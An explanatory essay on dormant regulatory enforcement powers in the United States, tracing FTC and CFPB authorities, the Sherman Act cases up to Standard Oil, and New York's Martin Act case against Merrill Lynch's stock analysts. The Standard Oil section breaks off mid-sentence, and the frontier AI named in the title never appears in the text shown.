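# Dormant enforcement powers and what has led regulators to use them, from the Sherman Act to frontier AI

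## What a dormant enforcement power is

An enforcement power is dormant when officials still have the legal authority to investigate or punish lawbreaking but do not use it, or use it only against minor offenders. Regulators in the United States hold many such powers. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), a federal agency for consumer protection and antitrust, has duties under more than 70 laws by its own count, and its staff probably do not use them all.

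Dormancy can end abruptly when an official uses a power that companies had stopped thinking about, often against an industry that barely existed when legislators wrote the law. A dormant power's activation is its first serious use, or its first use on a new kind of target. Its triggers are the conditions that help explain the timing, such as a change in politics, new evidence or a crisis. American examples range from the Sherman Act, the antitrust law Congress passed in 1890, to powers over the companies that now build frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI models of the day.

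### The parts of a power

An enforcement power has five parts: a statute, an official who holds it, the conduct it covers, a means of getting evidence, and a remedy. The FTC's best-known power, described in FTC (2025), has all five. The statute is section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act, and the commissioners hold the power. It covers "unfair or deceptive acts or practices" and unfair methods of competition. In competition cases, the commission can get evidence by subpoena, a binding demand for documents or testimony. In consumer cases, it uses a civil investigative demand, which is similar but can also compel written answers. The remedies range from an order to stop, which the commission can issue after a hearing, to court injunctions, refunds for consumers and, in some circumstances, civil penalties.

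Any one of these parts can go unused while the others are in daily use. The FTC brings section 5 cases every year, yet for four decades it hardly used one of the remedies available in them. Which official holds the power also matters, because several often have authority over the same conduct. When a federal agency doesn't act, a state attorney general, the state's chief legal officer, may have a similar power and use it.

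### Three kinds of dormancy

Some powers go unused from the start. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, passed after the 2008 financial crisis, gave the new Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) authority to examine the books of any nonbank financial company whose conduct it had reasonable cause to think risky for consumers. The bureau wrote a procedure for this in 2013. On April 25, 2022, it announced that it would begin such examinations, with financial technology firms among the targets, according to the law firm Orrick's *CFPB invokes dormant authority to examine nonbanks* (2022). The CFPB described the provision as "largely unused", and another law firm, Cadwalader, understood the bureau to mean that it had not used the 2013 procedure at all.

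Other powers fall out of use. Ordinarily a company that breaks section 5 of the FTC Act for the first time pays no civil penalty. A 1975 law made an exception. Once the FTC has condemned a practice in a contested order against one company, it can seek penalties from any other company that later does the same thing with actual knowledge that the practice is unlawful. FTC staff created that knowledge by sending companies a summary of the earlier cases. They ran a pilot in 1976, brought the first penalty cases in 1977 and had notified more than 2,000 firms within five years. Use then collapsed, and in the decade before 2021 the FTC used the power once, against shops that sold rayon as "bamboo", four of which paid $1.26 million. This history comes from Rohit Chopra and Samuel Levine's *The Case for Resurrecting the FTC Act's Penalty Offense Authority* (2021). Chopra had been an FTC commissioner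 and Levine ran its consumer protection bureau, so they could draw on internal memos that outsiders cannot check. They were also campaigning to bring the power back.

A dormant power is hardest to spot when officials use it regularly, but only on small targets. Before the mortgage crash, the FTC brought enough financial cases to look active to anyone counting them, but those cases concentrated on small-scale fraud. In 2007 it did sue Ameriquest, then the country's largest subprime lender, for breaking the rules on unwanted sales calls. It did not challenge the company's lending practices, over which state officials had obtained $325 million the year before.

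### Activation, new law and new readings

An activation differs from new legislation in that the words of the law stay the same. The FTC brought its first penalty cases in 1977, two years after Congress created the power, so they were the ordinary start of its use rather than an activation.

A new reading of a law in constant use changes the law's accepted meaning without changing its words. Section 13(b) of the FTC Act authorises the agency to seek injunctions in federal court and does not mention money. But from the 1980s courts read it as letting them order refunds and the surrender of illegal profits, and the FTC based most of its court work on that reading. In April 2021 the Supreme Court unanimously rejected it in *AMG Capital Management v. FTC*. The law's effect changed twice, though Congress had not altered the provision and the FTC had never stopped using it.

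In a pure activation, the law's words and meaning can stay the same, and only the decision to use the power changes, as at the CFPB in 2022. Many cases are less pure. A general law may cover a technology it does not name, but that authority is latent until someone tests it. The official who tests it both activates the power and asks a court to accept a reading that no court has considered. The defendant will naturally call this a new law made without a legislature.

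### Why officials leave powers unused

Lack of money explains much of why enforcement powers go dormant. The FTC had 1,719 full-time employees in 1980 and 894 in 1989. An agency that loses nearly half its staff has to drop some of its work, and slow, uncertain cases are the obvious ones to drop.

Beliefs about economics also mattered, and they helped bring about the FTC's cuts. James Miller, who became chairman in 1981, supported the cuts and thought that well-functioning markets protected consumers best. In 1984 the commission adopted a policy statement under which it would normally expect the market to correct itself. Chopra and Levine trace the disuse of the penalty power to this period. Judging by their own figures, though, these beliefs seem to be only part of the explanation. Miller left in 1985 and later commissions revived some of what he had shelved, but the penalty power remained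 unused.

Convenience probably kept the power dormant. Section 13(b) let the FTC go straight to a federal judge to freeze a defendant's assets and seek refunds. In 2018 the agency brought 40 consumer protection cases in federal court and 18 before its own administrative judges, but only eight that sought civil penalties. A regulator can neglect a stronger power for decades while it has an easier one, and the neglect becomes clear only when it loses the easier one, as the FTC did in 2021.

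Regulators also leave powers unused because they fear losing a case or spending too much to win it. To get refunds, the FTC had to estimate the harm, and a rich defendant could hire experts to produce surveys showing little of it. The agency often avoided that fight by accepting settlements without payment, as it did when Google in 2011 and Facebook in 2012 settled privacy charges. Caution can be justified, however. David Vladeck, who ran the FTC's consumer protection bureau from 2009 to 2012, told MLex for *Dust off neglected powers, Chopra urges FTC* that the agency was wary of writing rules "for very good reason", because a rule against a practice that has some honest uses takes far longer to make than one against a plain scam.

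Legislators can also put pressure on a regulator, because they control its budget and can take powers away. When the FTC tried to restrict advertising aimed at children, critics mocked it as the "National Nanny", and in 1980 Congress barred it from basing such a rule on unfairness. Legislators sometimes push for action instead. In the 1990s the commission voted three to two to drop an investigation of the Joe Camel cigarette campaign, then sued in 1997 after members of Congress asked it to reopen the matter. After the subprime collapse, Congress stripped the FTC of its authority to make rules on mortgages, debt collection and credit reporting, in part because the agency had done so little with its powers.

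### Courts and the decision not to enforce

People who want an agency to use an idle power can rarely get a court to order it. In the leading U.S. Supreme Court case, *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985), prisoners sentenced to die by lethal injection in Texas and Oklahoma had asked the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to act against the drugs, which it had never approved for executions. The FDA refused, and the prisoners sued. The Court held that courts presumptively cannot review an agency's refusal to enforce, because the Administrative Procedure Act, the general law on challenges to federal agencies, exempts decisions "committed to agency discretion by law".

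The reasons Justice Rehnquist gave for the majority also help explain why enforcement powers go dormant. An agency has to decide whether a violation occurred, whether its resources are better spent elsewhere, whether it would win, whether the case fits its policies and whether it has enough resources to act at all. He reasoned that judges are badly placed to second-guess these decisions. He added that an agency generally coerces nobody when it declines to act, but gives the courts something definite to review when it does act.

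The presumption does not hold where Congress has set guidelines for enforcement. The Court's example was a union election law under which the Secretary of Labor "shall" investigate a member's complaint and "shall" sue on finding probable cause. The majority also left open two situations: an agency that refuses only because it thinks it lacks jurisdiction, and one that has "consciously and expressly adopted" a policy so extreme that it abandons its duties. The second would be hard to apply to a power left unused for forty years if the agency never declared a policy of not using it, even though abandonment seems the natural objection to such long disuse.

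Justice Marshall agreed in *Heckler* that the FDA should win but disagreed with the majority's reasoning. He called a presumption against review "fundamentally at odds with rule-of-law principles" and would have let courts review refusals to enforce while deferring to any sensible reason the agency gave. He hoped the presumption would come to be seen as a relic of an unusual case, but it has lasted. A *Harvard Law Review* comment on *Natural Resources Defense Council, Inc. v. FDA*, a 2014 decision upholding the FDA's refusal to withdraw approval from potentially dangerous animal drugs, still treats *Heckler* as the governing rule on refusals to enforce.

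Courts seldom test a dormant power until somebody uses it, and officials and the politicians above them mostly decide when that happens. (*Heckler* did not decide whether a power can lapse through disuse.) One large exception is that others with legal standing can still bring their own suits when an agency chooses not to act, as Dowd points out in *Heckler v. Chaney (1985)*, a summary for higher-education administrators.

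### When an unused power may be working

Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite argued in *Responsive Regulation* (1992) that leaving a power unused can be a sign of success rather than a lapse. They picture enforcement as a pyramid. At the base, officials try to persuade firms to comply. If a firm does not cooperate, they send a warning letter, then seek a civil penalty, then prosecute, then suspend the firm's licence, and at the tip revoke it. If the firm starts to comply, the regulator is forgiving. Because firms believe the regulator will escalate, most comply at the bottom, and the harshest sanctions deter them simply by being available. On this view, the more severe the sanctions a regulator can escalate to, the less often it needs to escalate.

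The idea drew on a study of 96 Australian regulators, which identified a group the researchers called "benign big guns". The Reserve Bank could take over banks and seize gold, and the broadcasting tribunal could close a station by revoking its licence. The core members of the group never or hardly ever used such powers, and one observer described the tribunal's method as "regulation by raised eyebrows". Both the book and an earlier paper, Braithwaite's *Convergence in Models of Regulatory Strategy*, acknowledge that the data could not measure how well the 96 agencies achieved their goals. The study found that mild habits and enormous powers go together, but the same pattern would be expected if the agencies were timid.

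Ayres and Braithwaite also note a limit to their argument. A regulator whose only sanction is drastic, such as taking a television station off the air, may find it politically impossible to use for ordinary offences. Once firms realise this, the threat loses its force. An unused power may therefore deter firms strongly when it sits at the top of a full ladder of sanctions, but may not deter them at all when it is the regulator's only sanction.

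Several kinds of evidence would show whether an unused power still deters firms, and the most direct is how often firms engage in the forbidden practice. If the power deters them, the practice should be rare even while regulators leave the power unused. It was not rare in for-profit education. In 1980 the FTC charged the parent company of DeVry, a chain of technical schools, with misleading students about their job prospects, and in 2016 it charged DeVry with the same kind of deception.

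A threat also has to reach the firms it is meant to deter. The Australian regulators pressed their firms in private, and the FTC of the late 1970s sent thousands of warnings. An agency that announces its faith in self-correcting markets signals to firms that enforcement is unlikely.

The first use of a dormant power can help show whether the threat of enforcement was deterring violations. The threat was probably working if a thorough investigation finds few violations, but not if the practice is widespread in the industry. This test is imperfect because officials tend to revive a power where they already suspect a problem, and deterred violations produce no case files.

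### Questions for comparing cases

Seven questions make it possible to set one activation beside another, even when a century and a different body of law separate them.

1. How long had the power gone unused, and in which of the three ways? The CFPB's waited twelve years for a first use; the FTC's penalty power had an energetic youth and then decades of neglect.
2. Who revived it? The official may be a newcomer with a plan. Chopra, who announced the CFPB's move in 2022, had spent the previous years urging the FTC to take up its own idle powers.
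3. What had changed politically? An election, a new appointee or a shift in legislators' mood can alter the answer to a legal question that had looked settled inside the agency.
4. What evidence existed beforehand, and who had gathered it? Evidence that sat in public for years before anyone acted cannot by itself explain the timing.
5. Was there a crisis? The 2008 crash led Congress to create the CFPB's power over risky nonbanks, but the bureau's stated reason for using it in 2022 was the rapid growth of those companies' consumer business.
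6. What did the courts decide? Some defendants settle before any judge rules, which leaves the reach of the power as uncertain as before.
7. Did the use last? The FTC's bamboo settlements of 2013 were a genuine revival of the penalty power, and by 2021 they were still the only one in a decade.

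## The Sherman Act, 1890 to 1911

Congress passed the Sherman Act in July 1890, largely out of anger at Standard Oil, which John D. Rockefeller had built into a near-monopoly of American oil refining. The Supreme Court broke the company up under the Act in 1911. For much of the time in between, federal officials did not use their power to attack such companies. After they lost a case against a sugar monopoly in 1895, they brought no suit against a large merger for seven years.

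### What the Act forbids

Section 1 outlaws every contract, combination or conspiracy that restrains trade between states or with foreign countries, so it takes at least two parties to break it. A company acting alone can break Section 2, which makes it a crime to monopolise any part of that trade, or to attempt or conspire to do so. Under either section a court could impose a fine of up to $5,000, up to a year in prison, or both.

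Section 4 let the government ask a federal judge to stop a violation, and the most important cases of the period were brought under it. The section made bringing such suits "the duty" of the local US attorneys, acting under the attorney general. But Congress created no agency for the work and, according to a Department of Justice timeline, set aside no money for it before 1903. The government's 1912 list of cases, *The Sherman Antitrust Law*, gives the number of suits under each president.

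| President | Time in office with the Act in force | Suits | Suits per year (rounded) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harrison | 2 years 8 months | 7 | 2.6 |
| Cleveland | 4 years | 8 | 2.0 |
| McKinley | 4 years 6 months | 3 | 0.7 |
| Roosevelt | 7 years 6 months | 44 | 5.9 |
| Taft (to July 1912) | 3 years 4 months | 66 | 20 |

The totals count small and large targets alike. Four of Cleveland's eight suits were against railway workers in the strikes of 1894. McKinley's three were against livestock traders in Kansas City, coal dealers in California, and coal producers in Ohio and West Virginia. Even Roosevelt's 44 include suits against ice sellers in Oklahoma Territory and a grocers' association in Nome, Alaska.

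### E.C. Knight and the merger wave

In March 1892 the American Sugar Refining Company, known as the Sugar Trust, bought four rival refineries in Philadelphia and paid for them with its own shares. The four refined about a third of the country's sugar, and buying them gave the company control of about 98 per cent. Harrison's administration sued to undo the purchases. In January 1895, in *United States v. E. C. Knight Co*, the Supreme Court ruled eight to one against the government.

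Chief Justice Melville Fuller accepted that the company had a monopoly, but thought the Act did not cover it. The Constitution gives Congress power over commerce between the states, so the Act could reach only monopolies of that commerce. Refining sugar in Pennsylvania was manufacture, and "commerce succeeds to manufacture, and is not a part of it". Control of the refineries might affect sales in other states, but only indirectly. If indirect effects were enough, Fuller reasoned, Congress could regulate farming and mining too, and the states would have little business left to control. He also gave the narrower reason that the government had proved the company bought shares in refineries, but had offered no evidence that the company intended to restrain trade in sugar.

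Under the narrower reason, the government could have returned to court with evidence of what a trust did to its customers and suppliers. *Political Discretion and Antitrust Policy* (Baker, Frydman and Hilt, 2020) argues that a stronger case would probably have succeeded. All four refineries were in Pennsylvania, and the justices expected that state's attorney general to act against the merger. Richard Olney, the federal attorney general who took over the case, had little faith in the Act and thought free competition "thoroughly discredited" (Gordon, *Knight Company, E. C., United States v*).

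Later rulings favoured the government. In 1897 and 1898 the Supreme Court held that railroads broke the Act when they set rates together, and in December 1899 it ruled against makers of cast-iron pipe who had tried to control its price. The pipe case made clear that *Knight* had not put manufacturers wholly beyond the Act's reach. Mergers still appeared to be legal even though price-fixing was not, which may have encouraged competitors to merge.

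Firms merged on a scale the country had not seen before. Between 1896 and 1904, about 1,800 firms disappeared into nearly 160 combinations, about a third of which began with more than 70 per cent of their markets (Lamoreaux, 2019, *The Problem of Bigness*). The government filed no Sherman Act suit between May 1899 and March 1902, when the merger wave was near its height. The attorney general had said that any attempt to apply the Act to manufacturing corporations would end in "humiliating defeat".

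In ProMarket, Baker and colleagues call *Knight* a convenient reason for an administration that did not want to act. McKinley's two largest campaign donors were Standard Oil and the banker J. P. Morgan, who organised some of the biggest mergers. The economists are surely right that officials never tested whether *Knight* prevented them from acting, but it is less certain that the government would have won. When it later challenged a merger, with better facts and a determined president, it won by a single vote.

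### Roosevelt and Northern Securities

An anarchist shot President McKinley on September 6, 1901, and he died eight days later. His vice president and successor, Theodore Roosevelt, had criticised the trusts as governor of New York. Almost nothing else relevant to antitrust changed. The statute, Congress and the courts were the same, and Philander Knox remained attorney general.

Baker and colleagues used share prices to estimate what investors expected from the change of president. On the first day of trading after McKinley was shot, prices on the New York exchange fell 6.2 per cent on average. They rose 3.3 per cent when doctors reported that he was doing well, fell 5.1 per cent when he was suddenly near death, and rose 4.9 per cent after Roosevelt promised to continue his policies. On the days when prices fell, companies that had recently merged lost 1.5 to 2 percentage points more than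 the others, after allowing for general market movements. The second fall is the better evidence, because investors already knew about the shooting and the only news was that Roosevelt would become president. The main sample has only 48 companies and leaves out Standard Oil, which the exchange did not list.

The prices reflect investors' fears, but Roosevelt's intentions were less clear. In his first annual message he opposed banning monopolies and asked Congress for federal supervision of companies in interstate business, according to the Constitutional Rights Foundation. Congress passed few of the new antitrust laws he repeatedly requested as president, which left him with the 1890 Act.

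Roosevelt's first target was the Northern Securities Company, which the railroad magnate James J. Hill, Morgan and their associates set up in New Jersey in November 1901, two months after Roosevelt took office. It was created to hold the shares of two competing railroads, the Great Northern and the Northern Pacific, which ran roughly parallel from the Great Lakes to the Pacific. It came to own more than three-quarters of the Great Northern and nine-tenths of the Northern Pacific. Knox doubted that he could win a case against the company, but Roosevelt insisted that he find a way. They prepared the suit in secret and filed it on March 10, 1902. The share prices of recently merged companies again fell more than those of other companies on the news.

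Choosing a railroad avoided the difficulty in *Knight*, since the Court had twice held that the Act covered railroads, and a line from Minnesota to Washington State was clearly not a manufacturing business. The government also had most of the facts it needed already in a certificate of incorporation, a list of shareholdings and a map of the two routes.

The Court ruled for the government by five votes to four in *Northern Securities Company v. United States* (1904). Justice John Marshall Harlan, the lone dissenter in 1895, wrote for four justices. He held that the Act forbade every direct restraint on interstate commerce, reasonable or unreasonable, and that a company created to end competition between two railroads was such a restraint. In his view, the government did not have to prove that a complete monopoly had resulted. Justice David Brewer, who cast the fifth vote, thought the Act covered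 only unreasonable restraints but found this one unreasonable. Fuller dissented, as did Justice Edward White, who relied on *Knight*. The decree barred the holding company from voting its railroad shares and the railroads from paying it dividends on them. John Griggs, who had been McKinley's attorney general until a year before the suit, was one of the defence lawyers.

### The money and powers of 1903

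In February 1903, while the trial court still had the case, Congress gave the government a faster procedure and money for antitrust suits. The Expediting Act of February 11 let the attorney general certify a suit as one of general public importance. At least three judges, where the circuit had that many, then had to hear it before other business, and any appeal went straight to the Supreme Court. *Northern Securities* reached a final ruling in two years, compared with more than five for an earlier railroad case filed in January 1892. On February 25 Congress also appropriated $500,000 for antitrust cases, and by January 1904 Knox had used the money to hire six full-time employees.

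Between those two measures, on February 14, Congress created the Bureau of Corporations inside a new Department of Commerce and Labor. The bureau could investigate almost any company in interstate commerce except the railroads and other carriers that a separate commission already regulated. It could subpoena witnesses and documents and take testimony under oath. Its head reported to the president, who decided what to publish. Before 1903 the Justice Department could gather evidence through a lawsuit or a grand jury, but the government had no general means of examining a large industrial company before deciding to sue.

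The new power could hinder prosecutions, because the law gave witnesses immunity in exchange for their evidence. In July 1905 prosecutors obtained an indictment against the large meat-packing companies and their officers. The officers claimed immunity because they had already given information on the same matters to the Department of Commerce and Labor. In March 1906 a judge accepted this defence for the officers but not for the companies. Three months later Congress limited immunity to people who gave evidence under oath in obedience to a subpoena.

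### Standard Oil

Standard Oil's share of American refining rose from about 4 per cent to 90 per cent during the 1870s. Consumers had little to complain about, because the price of refined oil fell from about 25 cents a gallon to under 10 cents over the same years. Critics objected to how Standard treated its rivals. It obtained secret discounts from railroads, and many refiners sold out to Rockefeller rather than compete with Standard's cheaper freight.

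Ohio acted first, using its power over company charters. Ohio law did not let a corporation own shares in another, so Standard's lawyers had shareholders in its many companies hand their stock to a single board of trustees. When Ohio's attorney general, David Watson, learned of this, he sued to dissolve the Ohio company for breaking the terms of its charter. Mark Hanna, the Republican organiser who later ran McKinley's campaigns, warned him by letter that the litigation was "a great mistake" for a man hoping for promotion in the party. A later attorney general said Watson had also refused repeated bribes, but that claim is harder to substantiate. Watson won the case in 1892.

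The Ohio Supreme Court ordered the company to leave the trust but did not revoke its charter, a remedy that states still have. Standard dissolved the trust, moved its legal home to New Jersey, which had relaxed its law on holding companies, and kept its monopoly. Watson had exposed how Rockefeller's group controlled its companies, but his victory was of limited use to a later prosecutor because Standard had abandoned the arrangement he attacked. As other trusts reorganised in New Jersey, state suits declined and pressure on the federal government grew.

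The journalist Ida Tarbell's history of Standard, published as a book in 1904, described the company's secret rebates, forced sales and political dealings. Not all of it could be proved. An earlier inquiry into one charge, that Standard had bribed Ohio legislators to win a US Senate seat for its treasurer's father, had been inconclusive. Lamoreaux, drawing on later economic research, thinks Tarbell's central complaint was sound and that Standard owed its rise more to rebates than to any early advantage in efficiency.

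Tarbell's charges about the 1870s left open whether the railroads still favoured Standard after Congress banned rebates in 1887. In its 1906 report on the transport of oil, the Bureau of Corporations found that Standard had gone on receiving what amounted to rebates long after the ban, and the finding spurred Congress to close the gap in the law. This seems the most important of the facts that the government had previously lacked, because it was evidence that the conduct behind an old grievance had continued into recent years.

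The government sued in Missouri on November 15, 1906, naming Standard Oil of New Jersey along with Rockefeller and dozens of associated companies and people. The trial record ran to about 12,000 pages and covered 40 years of business, according to the Supreme Court Historical Society's *Standard Oil v. United States* (2025). It included the defence as well. Henry Flagler, Rockefeller's partner, testified that the railroad deals were lawful and that other companies received the same rebates, as Georgia State University's *Standard Oil Co. of New Jersey v. United States* recounts. Four judges would have been unusual for such a case before 1903;

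## New York's Martin Act and internet stock analysts, 1921 to 2003

The Martin Act, New York's 1921 law against securities fraud, came to give the state's attorney general unusually strong powers of investigation. The attorney general also had a reach that few other state officials could match, because a large securities firm could not easily leave Wall Street the way a trust that lost a case in Ohio could move to New Jersey. For most of the twentieth century, attorneys general used the law mainly against small swindlers. In April 2002 Eliot Spitzer used it against Merrill Lynch, the country's largest brokerage, and a year later ten firms agreed to pay a total of almost $1.4 billion.

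### A weak law that grew

Kansas passed the first state law against securities fraud in 1911. People called such statutes "blue-sky" laws, after hustlers who would supposedly sell shares in the sky if they could. New York was among the last states to pass one, and Thompson (2004), in *The History of the Obscure Law Eliot Spitzer Is Using*, describes its version as deliberately feeble. The attorney general could act against a fraud after it happened but had little control over who sold securities. The big financial companies preferred this because they disliked registering with the state, and a law that only punished fraud would clear away small-time crooks without troubling them.

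For four years the state spent almost nothing on enforcement. When the attorney general pursued some sham companies in 1923, a clause hindered him by giving immunity to anyone who testified or answered questions, much like the one that had freed the meat-packing officers in 1906. Albert Ottinger, the first attorney general to use the law aggressively, got the legislature to narrow the immunity. From 1925 he pursued prominent frauds and shut down the Consolidated Stock Exchange, a lesser offshoot of the New York Stock Exchange (NYSE). Financiers challenged him in court and lost.

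In a 1926 ruling that still matters, New York's highest court, the Court of Appeals, held that fraud under the Act covered conduct that tended to deceive the public, even if the seller had no "actual evil design". The legislature kept widening the law, as the court recounted in *People v. Credit Suisse Securities (USA) LLC* (2018). In 1955 legislators defined fraudulent practices to include any deception, concealment or false promise, and added criminal penalties.

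### What the attorney general can do

The attorney general can open an investigation in response to a complaint or because he or she believes it would serve the public interest. The attorney general can then subpoena witnesses and papers and question people under oath. Section 352, which the New York State Senate publishes as *Investigation by attorney-general*, makes it a misdemeanor to refuse without reasonable cause. It is also a misdemeanor for a witness to reveal what the investigators asked without the attorney general's permission. The attorney general therefore decides whether an investigation becomes public.

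Under Section 354, the attorney general can ask a judge, before suing, to order people to testify or hand over documents, and the judge must grant the request. According to the New York State Senate's *Examination of witnesses and preliminary injunction*, the attorney general need only state, on "information and belief", that the testimony is material and necessary. The judge may also issue a temporary injunction, and the testimony is filed with the county clerk.

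In a civil suit, the attorney general can seek a permanent injunction and the return of money. The state must show a material misstatement or omission, meaning one that a reasonable investor would probably have considered important. It need not prove that the seller meant to deceive or that any investor relied on the statement. By contrast, the federal Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) must prove scienter, a guilty state of mind, under its main antifraud rule, as Carlton Fields' *A New "Sheriff of Wall Street"* explains.

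Thompson also writes that people questioned under the Act have no right to a lawyer and no right against self-incrimination. The second claim looks overstated, because John Coffee, a securities law professor at Columbia University, expected a central witness in the Merrill case to invoke his Fifth Amendment right against self-incrimination if Spitzer called him to testify.

### Eighty years of small targets

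The Act never fell completely out of use. Attorneys general brought cases against Ponzi schemes, dishonest pharmacists, sellers of fake Salvador Dalí prints and boiler rooms that sold bad investments by cold call. They also used it to police sales of cooperative apartments and condominiums, which the legislature had brought under the Act in 1960. In April 2002 the Lawrence Journal-World's *Stock analysts focus of probe* called the Merrill inquiry the Act's first use in memory against such a prominent company.

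Thompson attributes this restraint to "an unspoken gentleman's agreement" between Wall Street and the attorney general's office. An unspoken agreement leaves no record, though, and two simpler explanations account for most of the facts without one. The first is that the big firms were major employers and political donors, which Slate thought had made challenging them a non-starter until the market crashed. The second is that once the SEC existed, from 1934, state officials could leave the large firms to it and take the cases that Coffee described as beneath its "radar screen". Both explanations require only that successive officials each saw more risk than reward in a large case.

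### The emails at Merrill Lynch

Share ownership spread during the 1990s, and by the market's peak in 2000 American households held about $7.7 trillion in stocks. Many small investors took advice from analysts at investment banks, who publicly rated companies' shares. The same banks earned fees from those companies for arranging mergers and selling new shares. Merrill Lynch's best-known internet analyst was Henry Blodget, a former journalist who became famous for correctly predicting that Amazon's shares would reach $400. *The Triangle Shirtwaist Fire and The Merrill Lynch Analyst Ratings Scandal* (Lucas, 2007) reports that Merrill offered companies his coverage as part of its pitch for banking work.

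When internet shares collapsed, investors who had followed such advice began to complain. One of them, Debasis Kanjilal, had put more than $500,000 into two technology stocks, relying on Blodget's reports. His lawyer alleged that Blodget had favoured one of them, InfoSpace, because it wanted to buy a Merrill banking client. Spitzer's office opened its inquiry in the first half of 2001. It demanded Merrill's records on share offerings, recommendations and analysts' pay, and received more than 100,000 pages.

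The emails were far blunter than the published research. Blodget had publicly recommended InfoSpace as one of the best ways to invest in the wireless internet while privately calling it "a piece of junk". Another message said that GoTo.com had "nothing interesting about company except banking fees". A senior analyst called the idea of independence from the banking division "a big lie". Joyce (2002) reported in *New York AG Hits Merrill on 'Tainted' Advice* that the head of the equity division had asked analysts to list their contributions to investment banking.

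Spitzer went to court on April 8, 2002, under section 354. In an affidavit quoted in Moss & Gilmore's *Rise and Fall of a Rock Star*, his office alleged that many ratings did not reflect the analysts' real opinions. It also alleged that Merrill had an undisclosed policy of never advising investors to reduce or sell, and so used only three of the five points on its rating scale. The judge ordered Merrill to disclose whether it had, or wanted, banking business from the companies it rated. Spitzer released the emails the same day. Merrill called his conclusions "just plain wrong" and objected that it had had no chance to contest them in court.

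By the time the two sides settled, Merrill's shares had fallen by more than $10, cutting its market value by over $9 billion, according to a newspaper story reposted by Indymedia UK as *Merrill Lynch to Pay $100 Million to Settle Analyst Charges* (2002). Spitzer was not the only cause of the fall. In CNN/Money's *Merrill gets extension* (2002), an analyst attributed part of the early pressure on the shares to worries about Merrill's coming results.

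Spitzer also said criminal convictions were possible. Less than two weeks later, Merrill agreed to publish its banking ties on a website. Coffee thought a settlement "virtually inevitable" because Merrill had to fear indictments of its senior executives. On May 21, Merrill agreed to pay $100 million, roughly 1.1 percent of the fall in its market value, without admitting guilt. It also agreed to stop paying its 800 analysts for helping to win banking fees (Clendenning 2002, *Merrill Lynch reaches settlement*).

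### Why the emails mattered more than the losses

Investors had been losing money on internet shares for two years by then, but the losses did not prove that Merrill had done anything wrong. An analyst who honestly recommends a share that later collapses has made a bad forecast rather than a false statement. To show that a rating misled people, a prosecutor needs evidence that the analyst did not believe it. The analysts' own emails supplied that evidence, which made them valuable even though the Martin Act does not require proof of intent.

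The conflict of interest was also already known. Spitzer said that pension funds and other large investors understood it and discounted the ratings accordingly. Small investors had lacked an example they could understand without knowing anything about investment banking, and the emails gave them one.

The later federal charges support this reading. Regulators accused all ten firms in the 2003 settlement of letting bankers influence research, but accused only Merrill, Credit Suisse First Boston and Citigroup's Salomon Smith Barney of issuing fraudulent research.

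### Why the SEC moved later

The SEC could have subpoenaed the same emails, but Spitzer's announcement "blindsided" the agency's enforcement staff, according to the SEC Historical Society's *The Enforcement Division*. The SEC joined the investigation late.

Federal regulators had treated the problem as one of industry practice. They and members of Congress had urged firms to improve voluntarily, and by April 2002 the NYSE and the National Association of Securities Dealers (NASD), which regulated its member brokers, had proposed new rules. Analysts would have to disclose their firms' banking relationships, and bankers would have less say over research, according to Investment Executive's *New York Attorney General turns up heat on Wall Street* (2002). Because such rules govern future conduct, regulators could write them without reading old emails. Another possible reason for the federal approach,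 which Coffee gave to the Pew Charitable Trusts, is that the SEC's chairman, Harvey Pitt, leaned towards deregulation.

The SEC's heavier burden of proof probably explains less, because the SEC sued Merrill and Blodget in April 2003, once the emails were public. Deciding to look for the emails had been harder, and a state official who had no part in the rule-making had more reason to do so.

Representative Richard Baker, who chaired the House subcommittee on financial markets, wrote to the other 49 state attorneys general, asking them not to copy Spitzer and threatening to have Congress curb their powers. By August 2002, state officials were nevertheless running between 12 and 15 investigations through their national association, with Alabama leading the one into Lehman Brothers.

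### The 2003 settlement

State and federal regulators announced the final terms on April 28, 2003. The amounts come from the SEC's *Ten of Nation's Top Investment Firms Settle Enforcement Actions* (2003).

| Purpose | Amount ($ million) |
|---|---|
| Penalties, including Merrill's earlier $100 million | 487.5 |
| Surrender of illegal profits | 387.5 |
| Independent research for customers | 432.5 |
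| Investor education | 80.0 |
| Total | 1,387.5 |

Salomon Smith Barney paid the most, $400 million, and Piper Jaffray the least, $32.5 million. None of the firms admitted or denied the charges. Blodget paid $4 million and accepted a ban from the industry.

The firms also had to separate their research and banking departments physically. They could no longer base analysts' pay on banking revenue, and bankers could not have any say in which companies analysts covered. Analysts could not attend pitches for banking business. For five years each firm had to offer customers research from at least three independent companies, and it had to publish its analysts' past ratings so that investors could check them. Two more firms joined the settlement in 2004.

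A court loosened some of the 2003 settlement's terms in 2010, and in 2015 the NASD's successor adopted a rule on the same conflicts. The banks cited that rule when they asked to end the remaining terms, and the SEC consented in December 2025, according to its *Global Research Analyst Settlement* (2025). Commissioner Mark Uyeda called the requirements "outdated and costly" (quoted in Roland, *US SEC backs off its part in a 2003 conflict-of-interest settlement*, 2025).

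### The argument over Spitzer's methods

Critics accused Spitzer of using the attorney general's office to win a higher one, and he was elected governor in 2006. The Manhattan Institute, a conservative think tank, said he tried to ruin people publicly for political ends and flouted a system of regulation that Congress had entrusted to the SEC. But ambition is common among attorneys general, and Spitzer's has no bearing on whether Merrill's analysts believed their ratings.

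The complaint about how he won is more serious. Under Section 354, Merrill got no hearing before the order, and its share price fell before any court had weighed the evidence. A firm in that position may settle a weak case as readily as a strong one. The New York Sun's *Blue Sky Justice?* raised the same objection in 2003, when the hedge fund Canary Capital paid $40 million to avoid what it called "protracted and complex litigation". Because Merrill settled, no judge decided whether its ratings broke the law.

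Lucas objects that Spitzer should have asked for legislation while public anger was high, because settlements depend on the next attorney general. After a fire at the Triangle Shirtwaist factory killed New York garment workers in 1911, a state commission used the outcry to win lasting safety laws.

Defenders reply that the SEC had left small investors unprotected, and that the abuses might never have come to light without the Act. Spitzer pointed out that conservatives had long wanted power to move from Washington to the states. *The Attorney General Goes to War* (Traub, 2002) recounts that he told an audience of conservative lawyers he had become "a fervent Federalist". The best evidence that the Merrill inquiry was justified is that federal regulators brought their own cases over the same conduct. That does not resolve the concern about procedure, since the next official to use section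 354 might have weaker evidence.

### The power after Spitzer

Spitzer went on to pursue mutual funds and the insurer AIG. The mutual fund settlements, including those in the SEC's parallel cases, passed $3 billion. His successors used the Act against banks that had sold mortgage securities before the 2008 crash. In one of those cases, the Court of Appeals finally had to decide how long the attorney general has to sue.

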